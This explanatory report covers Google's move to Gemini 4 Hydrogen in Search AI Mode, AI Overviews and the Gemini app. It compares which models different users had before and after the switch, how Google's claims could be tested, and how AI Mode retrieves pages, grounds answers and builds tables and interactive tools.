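# Google's switch to Gemini 4 Hydrogen in Search AI Mode and the free Gemini app

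## What Google announced on 12 November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Google began using a new language model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, to write the AI answers in its search engine. It also began offering the model in its Gemini chatbot to both free users and subscribers. A language model is software trained on a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing, which enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and write programs.

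Most people use such a model only inside a product. Owen (2026), in *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches*, compares the model to an engine and Search to the car around it, since Google can swap the engine without changing the dashboard. Outsiders find a change of model hard to judge because what they see also depends on which web pages Search finds, what instructions Google's engineers give the model and how they lay out the result. If answers improved in mid-November, the new model is one possible cause among several. Another is a core update, which is a broad change to the systems Google uses to rank web pages. Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, points out that the switch came two days into one.

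Google put Hydrogen into three products that are easy to confuse. AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that appear automatically above the links on an ordinary Google results page. AI Mode is the conversational part of Search, where users ask a question, get a written answer with links, and can ask follow-up questions. The Gemini app is a chatbot separate from Search, with free and paid plans. It can also work on files that a user uploads or on mail in a connected Gmail account.

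The November announcement changed AI Mode the most. In May 2026, Google's *A new era for AI Search* reported that AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users a year after its debut, and that the number of queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. The post gives no figure for how often those users return. It also announced that someone reading an AI Overview can type a follow-up question there and continue in AI Mode.

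Developers who call Hydrogen from their own software pay by the token, a chunk of text that is often shorter than a word. 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), a Chinese summary of the launch, gives the price as $1.50 per million tokens the model reads and $7.50 per million it writes. People using Search pay nothing, so Google covers the computing cost. With a billion users, small savings per answer add up, and users notice when a model is slow.

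### Hydrogen's place in the Gemini 4 family

Hydrogen, released on 12 November, is the fast and relatively cheap Gemini 4 model for everyday work. Rojas (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks*, calls it the workhorse tier beneath Argon and Carbon, the strongest reasoners of the Gemini 4 models. Google reserves those two for hard problems that take long chains of thought. On 3 September, Shao (2026) reported in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that the company's flagship had still not appeared, so Argon came out in the ten weeks before Hydrogen. Carbon came out just before Hydrogen, according to 송 (2026), in *제미나이 4 하이드로젠, 터미널벤치 18.2%에서 57%로…속도 2.5배 빨라졌다*.

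Until then, Google had used Flash, its earlier line of fast models, for that job. It made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default in AI Mode in May, and Gemini 3.8 Flash followed in September. 송 describes Hydrogen as taking over as the fast, economical model while dropping the Flash name. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) calls it the successor to the Flash line.

Google's own descriptions of the two models support this. In the model card for the older one, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind recommends it for running agents at low cost and lists software engineering among its uses. An agent here is a model that works through several steps and uses tools such as a search engine or a code editor. In the developer post for the newer one, *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), Google advertises nearly the same uses, namely cost-efficient agentic coding and debugging. According to TrustList, a token will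 also cost the same on either model from 1 January 2027.

According to Owen, relaying TechCrunch, Search does not use the strongest model because many tasks do not need it, and a faster, cheaper model of reasonable intelligence will do. A question about winter jackets is usually such a task, because the person asking wants an answer within seconds and several minutes of reasoning would add little.

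The tiers describe what each model is for and do not strictly rank ability. Google reported that Hydrogen, at its default setting, scored 51 points on the Intelligence Index, a composite test score compiled by Artificial Analysis, while Argon scored 50. 凤凰网 rightly warns that this does not make Hydrogen better at every task. *Gemini vient de lancer une importante mise à jour gratuite* (Rakt, 2026) places Hydrogen in the middle of the market, comparable to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. At least by these measures, free users of Google Search now get a model that is better than bottom-of-the-range.

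### Two posts for two audiences

Google published its main posts on the launch at the same hour. Robby Stein, the vice president in charge of the Search product, wrote *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) for people who search, and promises them more helpful, visual and intuitive responses. Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, wrote about the model in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) and calls it "our daily driver for agentic workflows".

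Google makes the broader promises in its Search post, which Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) summarises at length. Google says Search can now handle multi-part questions, hard-to-read typos and very specific requests. It says answers will link to a wider range of sites and contain more images, tables and custom-made tools, and that people will benefit whichever AI Mode language they use. Google also calls the change its biggest model upgrade to Search yet, but this claim can't be tested because Google doesn't say how it measures the size of an upgrade.

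Gizchina's *Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen Launches with Faster AI and Smarter Search* (2026) lists the main points of Google's more technical post about the model. Users can choose among four thinking levels, which set how much the model reasons before it answers. The model can take in up to a million tokens at once, enough for a long document or a large collection of code. Google also described Orchestrator, a tool for its software development platform, Antigravity. Orchestrator can have Carbon plan a job and Hydrogen do the routine coding. In Google's tests, splitting the work this way finished tasks 19% faster and used 24% less of a developer's quota on average.

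For the Gemini app, Google promised that Hydrogen would follow a user's instructions over a long conversation, write in the requested tone and format, and be able to draw on uploaded files, Gmail and Google Drive. According to 凤凰网, Google's main demonstration was an interactive 3D globe that Hydrogen built from live lightning data, with the strikes turned into visual effects and background music. The globe is attractive, but it is little evidence of how well the model will handle other requests.

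On 12 November, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search gets major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* that the model was live worldwide in AI Mode. Google was making less use of Hydrogen in AI Overviews, where it was for "your hardest questions", according to a statement by Stein quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Google Introduces Gemini 4 Hydrogen for More Nuanced and Complex Queries* (2026).

### The promises as claims that someone could test

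In the posts, Google makes six promises that matter to an ordinary user. Four concern Search, and Newsroom America reports no figures for them. The other two, on speed and false statements, compare Hydrogen with Gemini 3.8 Flash and come from Google's tests of the model rather than of Search.

**Multi-part questions and typos.** *Google Search Gets Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Blake, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who wants a winter jacket that keeps out the rain, costs less than $200 and suits both the trip to work and a Sunday stroll. A tester can count how many of these requirements each suggested jacket meets, and repeat this over a few hundred similar questions. Google's claim holds if Hydrogen's answers meet a larger share of the requirements than the earlier default's did. For typos, the tester asks each question twice, once spelled correctly and once garbled, and measures how often the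 two answers agree. The typos have to be severe, because Google's promise is about typos that are hard to understand, and search engines have corrected simple ones for many years.

Google has replaced the old model in AI Mode, so outsiders can compare the two versions of the product only if they have answers saved from before 12 November. Developers can still run 3.8 Flash and Hydrogen side by side through Google's paid interface, but that compares the models without the rest of Search. Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers*, expects that people will no longer have to keep rephrasing their questions. Google could check this from its own records, since it can presumably see how often people rephrase.

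Newsroom America quotes Stein as describing "a broader range of helpful links than before". Some of the coverage reported this as a promise of more links, which is a different claim, because an answer with twelve links to three websites has more links but a narrower range than one with eight links to eight websites. The right measure is the number of different sites linked per answer. Stein also says that people may find sites they would not otherwise have discovered. One could test this by checking how many of the linked sites are missing from the first pages of ordinary results for the same question. Whether the links are helpful is harder to test, since somebody has to open them and judge.

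The promise of **more visual answers** is the easiest to check, by counting how many answers to a fixed set of questions contain an image, a comparison table or an interactive tool. Finding a baseline is harder, because in May Google had already promised that Search would assemble tables, graphs and simulations to suit a question, free for everyone by the summer. Some of what people noticed in November may have come from that earlier feature. Counting tables also doesn't show whether their contents are right. Owen advises checking every cell, because a table can make a guess look like a settled fact.

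**Gains in every AI Mode language.** Google says that the richer understanding of language applies across all AI Mode languages that its models support. A single supported language without an improvement would refute this claim, so it is the most easily refuted of the six. It would also take the most work to confirm. In May, Google extended an AI Mode feature that draws on a user's Gmail and photos to 98 languages, so a complete test would need questions and competent judges in about a hundred languages. Each language would need its own result, because an average could hide a loss in Swahili behind a large gain in English.

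Google gave a figure of 2.5 times the speed of Gemini 3.8 Flash for completing tasks, but reports differ on which tasks it covers. Gizchina reports that Hydrogen finishes some coding tasks up to 2.5 times faster. 24matins' *Google Search passe à la vitesse supérieure grâce à Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) says "up to" in its summary but later applies the figure to tasks in general, without that qualifier. If a typical task takes 100 seconds on the old model, a general speed-up of 2.5 times would cut it to 40 seconds, whereas "up to" describes only the best case and leaves the typical time unknown. Neither version measures how long AI Mode takes to answer. For Search, Google says only that the richer answers will arrive "at the speed of Search", without giving a number.

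**Fewer hallucinations.** A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. Blake reports that Google found fewer fabricated claims from Hydrogen than from 3.8 Flash, but does not give the size of the drop. Blake adds that these are the company's own test results and do not guarantee that a given answer is correct. A test of this claim has to specify the denominator in advance, because a model that writes shorter answers will make fewer false statements even if each sentence is as unreliable as before. It also has to specify whether the model can look things up while it answers, as it does in AI Mode, because a model that uses web pages can misread them or repeat their errors as well as invent facts. Owen notes that Google reports no accuracy figures for the new Search answers, so the lower rate of fabrication in the model's own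 tests cannot be assumed to hold for them.

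## Who gets Hydrogen, and which model it replaced

Google compares Hydrogen with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but people who use Google without paying probably did not switch from one to the other on 12 November. They had an older model in AI Mode and a smaller one in the Gemini app, and in the app they now get Hydrogen for only some of their prompts.

The default is the model that answers when the user has not chosen one. A model is available if the user can select it by name. Under Auto, Google's software selects a model based on each prompt, so a user may get Hydrogen for one question and a weaker model for the next, and cannot control which.

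机器之心's *谷歌新Gemini 4，跑分超Argon，搜索引擎上免费用* (2026) calls Hydrogen the successor to 3.8 Flash, meaning that it takes over that model's role in Google's product line. A new model can also replace the one that previously answered a person's questions in the same place, but calling Hydrogen the successor in the product line leaves open how many people had been using 3.8 Flash.

| Product and user | Before 12 November | From 12 November |
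|---|---|---|
| AI Mode, default for everyone | Gemini 3.5 Flash, at least until 2 September | Hydrogen |
| AI Mode, extra options for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers | 3.8 Flash and Pro in September, Carbon from early November | Carbon, joined by Neon on 3 December |
| AI Overviews | Gemini 3, the default that Google announced in January | Hydrogen for the hardest questions; Google named no model for the rest |
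| Gemini app without a plan | Flash-Lite | Hydrogen when Auto selects it |
| Gemini app with a paid plan | Flash-Lite and Flash, plus Pro for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers | Hydrogen, which subscribers can select by name |

### AI Mode

People who use AI Mode without paying cannot choose a model, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 3.8 Flash To AI Mode* (2 September). They get the default, so their model changes only when Google changes the default.

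Google has changed the default model three times in a year. In December 2025 it made Gemini 3 Flash the default, in a rollout that Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Gemini 3 Flash as Default in Gemini App* describes as gradual and worldwide. According to PPC Land, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced it on 19 May 2026, when Google presented the new model at I/O, its annual developer conference. Google said at the time that the new default was for everyone, in every country. Hydrogen replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash on 12 November.

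Subscribers saw new models much more often. Gemini 3 Pro became an option in AI Mode in November 2025, a month before 3 Flash became the default. On 14 August 2026 Google added 3.7 Flash to the menu, in English only, and less than three weeks later it added 3.8 Flash. Both required a subscription to Google AI Pro or Google AI Ultra, the two most expensive of Google's three AI plans. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Using Gemini 3.8 Flash In AI Mode* (2026) said that Google had not yet given free users 3.7 Flash, though one would expect it to once 3.8 Flash was out.

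3.8 Flash was not the default when it came out on 2 September, and free users of AI Mode probably went straight from 3.5 Flash to Hydrogen. If so, they had spent almost six months on the oldest of the four Flash models that Google released between May and September. This is the more likely history because Google had announced the May and November defaults prominently, and had already dropped 3.7 Flash from the menu that Stein showed in September without first giving it to free users. Search Engine Journal thought that Google might promote 3.8 Flash later and advised readers to watch for this. The evidence here does not rule out that Google did so in the ten weeks before Hydrogen arrived.

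Cost is a plausible reason for the delay. An optional model for subscribers handles far fewer questions than the default for all users, so Google can offer a new model to subscribers as soon as it is ready and take longer to decide whether to pay to run it for everyone.

It is also unclear whether Hydrogen answers every question when a user doesn't choose a model. The menu Stein showed in September had three options: Auto, 3.8 Flash and Pro. Stein did not say which models Auto could select. Google may therefore have been using more than one model for subscribers who didn't use the menu, and it has not said whether it does something similar for free users now that Hydrogen is the default.

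### AI Overviews

In AI Overviews, Google uses Hydrogen for what Stein called users' hardest questions. Software called a router therefore has to estimate how hard each question is before a model answers it. Google has not published how its router makes this estimate or what share of questions it sends to Hydrogen. Readers have no reliable way to tell whether Hydrogen wrote a given AI Overview.

Google has used this arrangement before. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it first used a router to send only the most difficult AI Overviews questions to the new model, according to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*. Google's *Just ask anything* later announced that Gemini 3 would be the default for AI Overviews worldwide. 9to5Google (2026) reported the change on 27 January, so the routing stage lasted a little over two months. On the same schedule, Hydrogen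 would become the AI Overviews default in early 2027, but this is a single precedent and Google has not promised to make that change.

The January default is also the best available guess for which model Hydrogen replaced in AI Overviews, though Google may have moved AI Overviews to a later version between January and November. Either way, Hydrogen replaced the earlier model only for the questions that the router rated hardest.

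This is harder to see because a follow-up question takes the user from an AI Overview into AI Mode. Someone who asks an easy question, such as the boiling point of water at altitude, may read a summary by one model. If they then ask how much longer to boil an egg in Denver, they are in AI Mode, where Hydrogen is the default. The user sees one conversation, but two models may have written the answers.

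### The Gemini app

Free users of the Gemini app lost access to better models shortly before they got Hydrogen. In December 2025, Google had replaced 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash as the free default. From 9 October 2026, it limited non-subscribers to Flash-Lite, its smaller and cheaper line, according to Google's help page *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*. Subscribers to AI Plus, the lowest paid tier, kept Flash-Lite and Flash. AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers kept both and could also use the Pro model.

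Accounts of the October change differ on whether free users got Flash-Lite 3.1 or 3.5, and Google's help page lists models by line, without version numbers. Because the model is known only to belong to a line below Flash, a free user's experience in October cannot serve as an exact baseline for comparison with Hydrogen.

Five weeks later, Google began giving these users Hydrogen through Auto. 凤凰网 reports that for people without a subscription, Google's system decides from the prompt whether to use Hydrogen. Paying users can select it themselves, according to a second 凤凰网 article, whose headline says everyone can use the model. That is true in the sense that no group is shut out, but free users can't choose Hydrogen for a particular letter or spreadsheet, and may get a weaker model without knowing.

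How much free users gain depends on what share of their prompts Auto sends to Hydrogen, which Google has not disclosed. The announcement is equally consistent with nine in ten and one in ten. If the share is nine in ten, Google has more than reversed the October cut for nearly everything a free user asks, but if it is one in ten, most free users will spend most of their time on whatever model Auto uses otherwise, presumably still Flash-Lite.

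Google also has not explained what makes a prompt suitable. Hydrogen's advertised strengths suggest that a request to build a small interactive program, or to make a table from several uploaded files, is more likely to go to it than a request for a synonym, but this is a guess. Routing may also depend on things other than the prompt, such as how busy Google's computers are.

Free users currently have more dependable access to Hydrogen in AI Mode, where it is the default, than in the Gemini app. AI Mode is therefore the better choice for free users who want Hydrogen to answer an ordinary question about the world, but it is a poor substitute for tasks that need the app's own features or its handling of the user's files.

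### Did Hydrogen replace 3.8 Flash?

In the product line, yes. For individual users, the statement fits only a minority.

Hydrogen most clearly replaced 3.8 Flash for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers who had been selecting that model by hand, in AI Mode or in the Gemini app. *Google Brings Gemini 4 Neon to Search AI Mode* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December menu in AI Mode with three Gemini 4 models and does not mention 3.8 Flash, so these subscribers seem to have lost the old option there and gained Hydrogen. They also now get Hydrogen by default, while they had to open a menu to get 3.8 Flash.

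The model that Hydrogen replaced is less certain for AI Plus subscribers. Google's October table lists their model in the Gemini app as "Flash", without a version. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's September launch post offered 3.8 Flash in consumer products to Pro and Ultra subscribers, so AI Plus subscribers may have had an earlier Flash. In AI Mode, they appear to have been in the same position as free users, because Google announced the options there only for Pro and Ultra.

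The statement is probably false for free users of AI Mode, who seem to have had 3.5 Flash, and false for free users of the Gemini app, who had Flash-Lite. In AI Overviews, the last default Google is known to have announced was Gemini 3, and Hydrogen took over only part of the work.

Google's comparisons may therefore understate how much the model improved for free users of AI Mode. Suppose Hydrogen answers 80 out of 100 test questions correctly, 3.8 Flash 75 and 3.5 Flash 65. Google would report a gain of five points, but a free user of AI Mode who had been on 3.5 Flash would have gained fifteen. These figures are invented, but it is reasonable to assume that 3.8 Flash scores higher than 3.5 Flash, because Google described 3.8 Flash as a significant improvement on 3.7 Flash in coding and multi-step reasoning.

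Google tested Hydrogen's speed against 3.8 Flash, so the results don't show whether it is faster or slower than 3.5 Flash. In the free Gemini app, Hydrogen replaces a model that Google made small and cheap, and small models often start and finish answers sooner. Some free users could therefore get better but slower answers, which would be consistent with Google's speed tests.

### What users can see and choose

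Google has changed the names in its menus almost as often as the models. In January, 9to5Google reported that people using AI Mode in Google's mobile app could choose between "Default" and "Thinking" in the plus-button menu, which didn't show model names. By September, subscribers could see 3.8 Flash listed by name between Auto and Pro. Google's support page for the menu still listed only "Fast" and "Pro", and had not changed since 3.7 Flash arrived in August. Search Engine Journal concluded that the menu on a user's screen was the only record of which model had answered.

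Free users don't have even that record, because they don't choose a model. They can infer from the announcement that Hydrogen is now the default in AI Mode. In the Gemini app they would have to guess from the answer itself, which is unreliable because a fast model and a strong one may give nearly identical answers to an easy question. Anyone comparing answers from before and after 12 November therefore needs to record the date, product and plan with each answer, and the model's name wherever Google shows it.

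Google discloses more about usage limits in the Gemini app than about routing. It moved adults to limits based on how much computing their requests use on 17 May 2026, and under-18s on 24 July. Long chats, complex prompts and features such as video generation use up more of the allowance. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit.

The help page gives the computing allowances of the paid plans as multiples. AI Plus subscribers get twice the standard limits that free users have, and AI Pro subscribers get four times. AI Ultra comes in two versions, with five or twenty times the AI Pro limits, or 20 or 80 times the standard limits. Nobody can convert these multiples into a number of questions, because Google does not say how large the standard allowance is and some questions use more computing than others.

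Users can also set a model's effort to low, medium or high. More effort can give a more thorough answer but uses more of the allowance. Google warns that premium models, such as Pro, bring users to their limit sooner. The page describes the system before Hydrogen, so it does not cover how much of a free user's allowance a Hydrogen answer uses. If Hydrogen takes more computing than Flash-Lite, as one would expect of a more capable model, Auto could use up a free allowance faster by choosing Hydrogen, and the user would not see why.

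These rules are for the Gemini app, and nobody should assume that they hold in AI Mode.

### Neon in AI Mode

Three weeks after the switch, Google gave subscribers the option of using Gemini 4 Neon in AI Mode. Google had released Neon, which is between Hydrogen and Carbon in strength, on 18 November. Schwartz (2026) reported on 3 December in *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* that people with AI Pro or Ultra should see Neon in the menu next to Hydrogen. Stein recommended it for "tougher, multi-step" questions and promised direct answers with fresh information and links.

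Carbon had been the subscriber-only model in AI Mode since early November, so paying and free users were already divided before Neon arrived. Neon gave subscribers an option between Hydrogen and Carbon when Hydrogen was too weak for a question. In the Gemini app, Google labels Hydrogen "Everyday help", Neon "Deeper analysis" and Carbon "Code & complex work", according to KBY Technologies' *Gemini 4 Neon in Google AI Mode*. Faisal reports much the same labels in AI Mode.

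Google added 3.8 Flash and Hydrogen to AI Mode in Search on the day it released them, but took fifteen days to add Neon. Google has given no reason. It may have needed time to make a slower model fast enough for a search engine, but it may equally have had other priorities.

To use Neon, an AI Pro subscriber presses the plus button in the search bar, on a phone or a computer, and picks the model. Search then switches to AI Mode automatically. Subscribers who do not pick Neon get Hydrogen, as free users do, so people who subscribed hoping for better search results may never notice a difference.

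Google is releasing Neon in stages, so some subscribers may have to wait a few days for it. Faisal describes the rollout as global, citing Rajan Patel, another Google Search executive. KBY Technologies is more cautious and notes that the reports it relied on did not name the countries. Neither found a published usage limit for Neon in AI Mode, which could affect whether it is worth subscribing for.

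KBY Technologies suggests that subscribers ask Neon and Hydrogen the same hard question, open the sources that each answer links to, and keep the model that is right more often. This is sensible, but either model could answer one question correctly by luck, so ten or twenty questions of the kind the subscriber usually asks would be a better test.

Free users still get Hydrogen in AI Mode, and Google has not said whether they will ever get Neon. In the past year, Google has made some models the default after a limited release, as it did with Gemini 3 in AI Overviews, and removed others from the menu without making them the default, as it apparently did with 3.7 Flash.

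## How AI Mode turns a question into an answer

AI Mode combines a language model with Google's search engine. The model interprets the question and writes the answer, and the search engine finds web pages to base it on. Dounia Berrada, an engineering director at Google Search, calls the model the "brain" and the search engine the "library", according to Gadget Hacks. In November Google replaced the model with Hydrogen. The search engine still draws on the same pages, so any improvement from Hydrogen should show in how AI Mode uses them.

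Google describes most of the process in its documentation for website owners. AI Mode interprets the question, splits it into several searches, runs them at the same time, picks out useful passages, writes an answer, attaches links and chooses a format. In practice, one model may do several of these steps together. Google's patents go into more detail, but companies patent many methods they never use, so the patents show only what Google may be doing.

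Sood's example, which involves every step, is a buyer who wants a laptop that is light, has excellent battery life and can edit video without slowing down.

### Splitting the question

The model first has to interpret what the buyer means. If they type "lite labtop all day batery for editting vids", a better model is more likely to recover the intended words and recognize that it is much harder for a laptop to last all day editing video than showing email. If the buyer hasn't mentioned a budget, even a better model can only guess one, request one, or cover several price ranges.

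The next step is query fan-out, which Google defines in its guide for website owners as a set of related queries that the model generates and runs concurrently to find more results. In the guide's example, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Fan-out can therefore add angles the person didn't mention, such as chemicals and prevention, as well as divide a question into parts.

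For the laptop, the subqueries might look like this. They are illustrative, because Google has not published the ones it would run.

| Purpose | Illustrative subquery | What the results may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | lightest 14-inch laptops 2026 | Whether the weight is for the version with the faster graphics chip |
| Battery | laptop battery test while editing video | Whether the tester edited video or only played it |
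| Editing | best laptops for editing 4K video | Whether the machine slows down once it gets hot |
| All three together | light laptop for video editing with long battery life, review | Whether the review is still current |
| Price | price and stock of a particular model | Whether the price is for the version in the review |

A better model can write a search for every requirement, using words that reviewers use. It may also add the fourth search. Without it, the first three could return separate lists of light, long-lasting and fast laptops, with no machine on all three.

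AI Mode used fan-out before Hydrogen. In May 2025, Google's *AI in Search* described AI Mode as breaking a question into subtopics and issuing many queries at once. That November, Google said Gemini 3 brought a "major upgrade" to the technique and could perform even more searches. A year later, Stein wrote that Hydrogen's reasoning "supercharges" fan-out, Newsroom America reports. Google has not said how many searches Hydrogen runs or how often it covers every part of a question.

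The model in AI Mode needs to choose a few good searches because it has to answer much sooner than Deep Search, a research tool that Google offers to subscribers. Deep Search issues hundreds of searches and takes minutes to write a report, according to Google's *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search*.

Google probably has its own measurements. Nikola Todorovic, who leads an engineering team at Google Search, described the company's testing on its podcast *Search Off the Record*, according to a transcript published by Search Engine Journal. Engineers show human raters results from the current and experimental versions of Search side by side, and managers then decide whether to launch the change. Todorovic said that AI features go through the same process. Google has not released a comparison of Hydrogen with the previous default, though one would answer many of the questions the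 announcement leaves open.

### Searching the web and Google's own data

AI Mode's searches still rely on Google's older systems. Todorovic called the retrieval and ranking beneath AI Overviews "old school", and said that AI Mode has newer infrastructure and its own fan-outs but still depends on Search. According to the guide for website owners, Google's core ranking systems retrieve the pages.

Those systems draw on the index, Google's stored record of the web. A page can appear in an AI answer only if it is in the index and Google is allowed to show it in ordinary results with a snippet, the short extract below a link. The site's owner must also allow Google to use the page. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes a switch, which Google began testing in June 2026, that lets owners keep their sites out of AI answers. If the only careful battery test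 of a laptop is on a site that has opted out, AI Mode cannot use that test in its answer, however good its model is.

The model has some influence over which pages come back because it writes the subqueries, but the ranking systems determine which pages come first for each one.

AI Mode also searches outside the web index. Google's *AI features and your website* describes fan-out as covering "subtopics and data sources", and according to the newer guide, answers can include product listings and local business information. Shops send Google their prices and stock through Merchant Center, so an answer about laptops could get the current price from there.

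To use such a source, a model needs tool calling. The model writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool, such as a product search, and gives inputs such as the laptop's name and the buyer's country. Other software runs the request and returns the result, which the model reads before it continues. In *Оновлення пошуку Google обіцяє кращі відповіді на найскладніші запитання*, a Ukrainian account of the launch, Сизов (2026) reports Google's claim that Hydrogen is better at calling the right tools and can therefore answer each part of a question more precisely. In the laptop example, Hydrogen could look up today's price where a weaker model would repeat one from a March review. Better tool calling would not correct a wrong price that the shop had sent to Google.

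Running searches at the same time is faster than running them one by one, because the whole batch takes about as long as its slowest search. But some searches depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, AI Mode can't check the price of a particular laptop until it has found that laptop. Google says its models identify more supporting pages while generating a response, which suggests that searching can continue after the first batch.

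### From pages to an answer with links

Most of a retrieved page is irrelevant to the question, so AI Mode has to find the useful passages. For example, a laptop review might correctly report 18 hours of battery life when playing a film on a dim screen and five hours when editing video. A buyer who asks about battery life during video editing needs the second number. Picking it out takes reading comprehension, so a better model should help a good deal. However, if no reviewer measured battery life during editing, even a better model can't extract that number from the reviews.

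Grounding means writing an answer from retrieved documents that support it. Google's guide equates it with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software retrieves pages and the model then uses them to write the answer. Grounding lets AI Mode use information newer than the model's training data and gives readers sources to check.

The model still composes the text and can mix what it has just read with what it learned in training, so not every sentence is tied to a page. This is sometimes harmless. Todorovic and the podcast's host, Martin Splitt, gave the capital of France as an example of a fact a model can supply without searching. But laptop prices and battery tests go out of date, so the buyer should want a source for those.

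Google says the links in an answer lead to pages that support it. Because its models also look for supporting pages while writing the answer, a linked page may agree with a sentence without being its source. Such a link is still useful, but two of them may be weaker evidence than they seem if both pages copied the battery figure from the manufacturer. A better model can match links to sentences more accurately and leave out statements it found no support for.

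It can also show where information is missing. Owen points out that a human research assistant would mention which search found little, while an AI answer can place one weak finding beside two strong ones without warning. For the laptop buyer, "I found no battery test during video editing" would be more useful than a confident guess. Google's promise that Hydrogen addresses each part of a question would be more welcome if it included telling users when a part has no good answer.

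### Why questions with many parts are fragile

Suppose the buyer adds a price limit, a memory-card slot and delivery by Friday, for a total of six requirements. If AI Mode gets each requirement right with probability p, and errors are independent, the probability that it gets all n right is pⁿ, or p⁶ here.

If the model gets each part right 95% of the time, it would get all six right about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), so this buyer would get an answer with at least one mistake about a quarter of the time. At 98% per part, the whole answer would be right about 89% of the time. To get the whole answer right 95% of the time, the model would need to get each part right 99.1% of the time.

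These figures show why Google might see large benefits from a modest improvement, although they are not measurements of Hydrogen. Three extra percentage points per part add fifteen points to the six-part answer. The figures also show why people should be most careful with the long questions that Google now encourages them to ask.

The assumption of independence often fails. If AI Mode confuses two laptops with similar names, it may get the weight, battery life and price wrong together. An outdated review that supplies several facts has the same effect. When errors cluster this way, more answers are entirely correct, but the faulty ones contain more mistakes. The share of fully correct answers can range from 70%, if no answer contains more than one error, to 95%, if the six parts are always right or wrong together. The formula's 74% is close to the bottom of this range and is probably somewhat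 too low for questions whose parts share sources.

Parts also differ in difficulty. If five parts each have a 99% chance of being correct and a sixth has a 70% chance, the chance that the whole answer is correct is only about 67%, and the hard part accounts for nearly all of the risk. In the laptop question, the hard part is likely to be battery life during editing, so the buyer should open the link for that first.

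The formula also misses an error that matters in shopping. Every fact in the answer can be true even though no single machine fits the description. For example, the weight may be for the basic version and the editing speed for one with a heavier graphics chip. The question therefore has a seventh part, which is whether all the facts describe the same machine.

### Tables, maps and tools made on request

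After AI Mode has found the facts, the model can arrange them in a table, a map or a graph. A table suits the laptop question, with one row per laptop and one column per requirement. A map helps someone choosing a neighbourhood, and a graph helps someone following a price over time.

An interactive tool is a small program that the model writes for one question and that runs in the user's browser. Stein's example, which Owen relays from The Verge, is an animated driving simulation that Search generated to answer a technical question. The laptop buyer might get a slider for trading weight against battery life, although a table would probably be enough.

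In November 2025, Google Research explained how this works. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives Gemini 3 Pro tools such as web search and image generation, and detailed instructions on planning and layout. The model writes a complete web page, and other software corrects common faults before the user sees it. An early version of the instructions required search results to support every factual claim on the page. Such an instruction makes invented facts less likely, but it does not include a check of the finished page.

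Hydrogen inherited AI Mode's generated interfaces, which Google first offered to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. The free version Google promised in May was to run on Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Search just got the biggest makeover in nearly 30 years*. By August, generated interfaces were available in AI Mode worldwide in English and had begun to appear in AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages*. The article's examples include an interactive pH scale and a mortgage calculator. At that point, Google had not explained which questions trigger a generated interface or how often one appears.

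The choice of model matters more here than for a table, because the model has to write working code. Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) tested several models on prompts from a chatbot-testing site. In their full paper, they report errors in 29% of outputs with Gemini 2.0 Flash and in none with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3, though they still list occasional coding errors as a limitation.

### Whether people prefer visual answers or understand them better

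Google's researchers showed raters two finished results for the same prompt and asked which was better. On the prompts from the chatbot-testing site, raters chose the generated interface over ordinary formatted text in 82.8% of comparisons and the text in 13.9%. A second set of prompts was closer to what people ask AI Mode, with requests such as finding the best phone or comparing air fryers. On that set, raters chose the interface 90.5% of the time.

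Raters preferred web pages by freelance developers to the generated interface more often than the reverse. They chose the developer's page in 50% of comparisons on the first set and 55.5% on the second, and the generated interface in 35.3% and 30%. The rest were ties. Google paid the developers $100 to $130 a page for roughly three to five hours' work.

However, Leviathan and colleagues showed the raters results prepared in advance, so the raters never had to wait the minute or two that generating one could take. Letting people use a page while the model was still writing it cut the delay by about half. Google now advertises interactive visuals that Search builds "in real-time", and Hydrogen may well be much faster than the research system. Even so, the raters' preference for pages they saw without delay is weak evidence that someone choosing a laptop would wait thirty seconds for one.

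*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford and Georgia Tech, found a similar result with a different system. It compared answers to 100 requests, with three people judging each pair. The judges preferred generated interfaces to text from Claude 3.7 in 84% of cases, but to text from GPT-4o in only 69%. The lead was much smaller against the better text, so part of the preference in such studies may reflect weak text. Against GPT-4o, the interfaces won 80% of comparisons on looks and 54% on how efficiently a person could complete the task.

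Judges' preferences also varied by subject. They preferred the interface for 93.8% of requests about data analysis, but for only half of those about advanced AI, where the researchers think a linear explanation still works well. The preference was weaker for short questions than for detailed ones. A shopper comparing laptops is probably among those who gain most, because they have a lot of structured information to take in.

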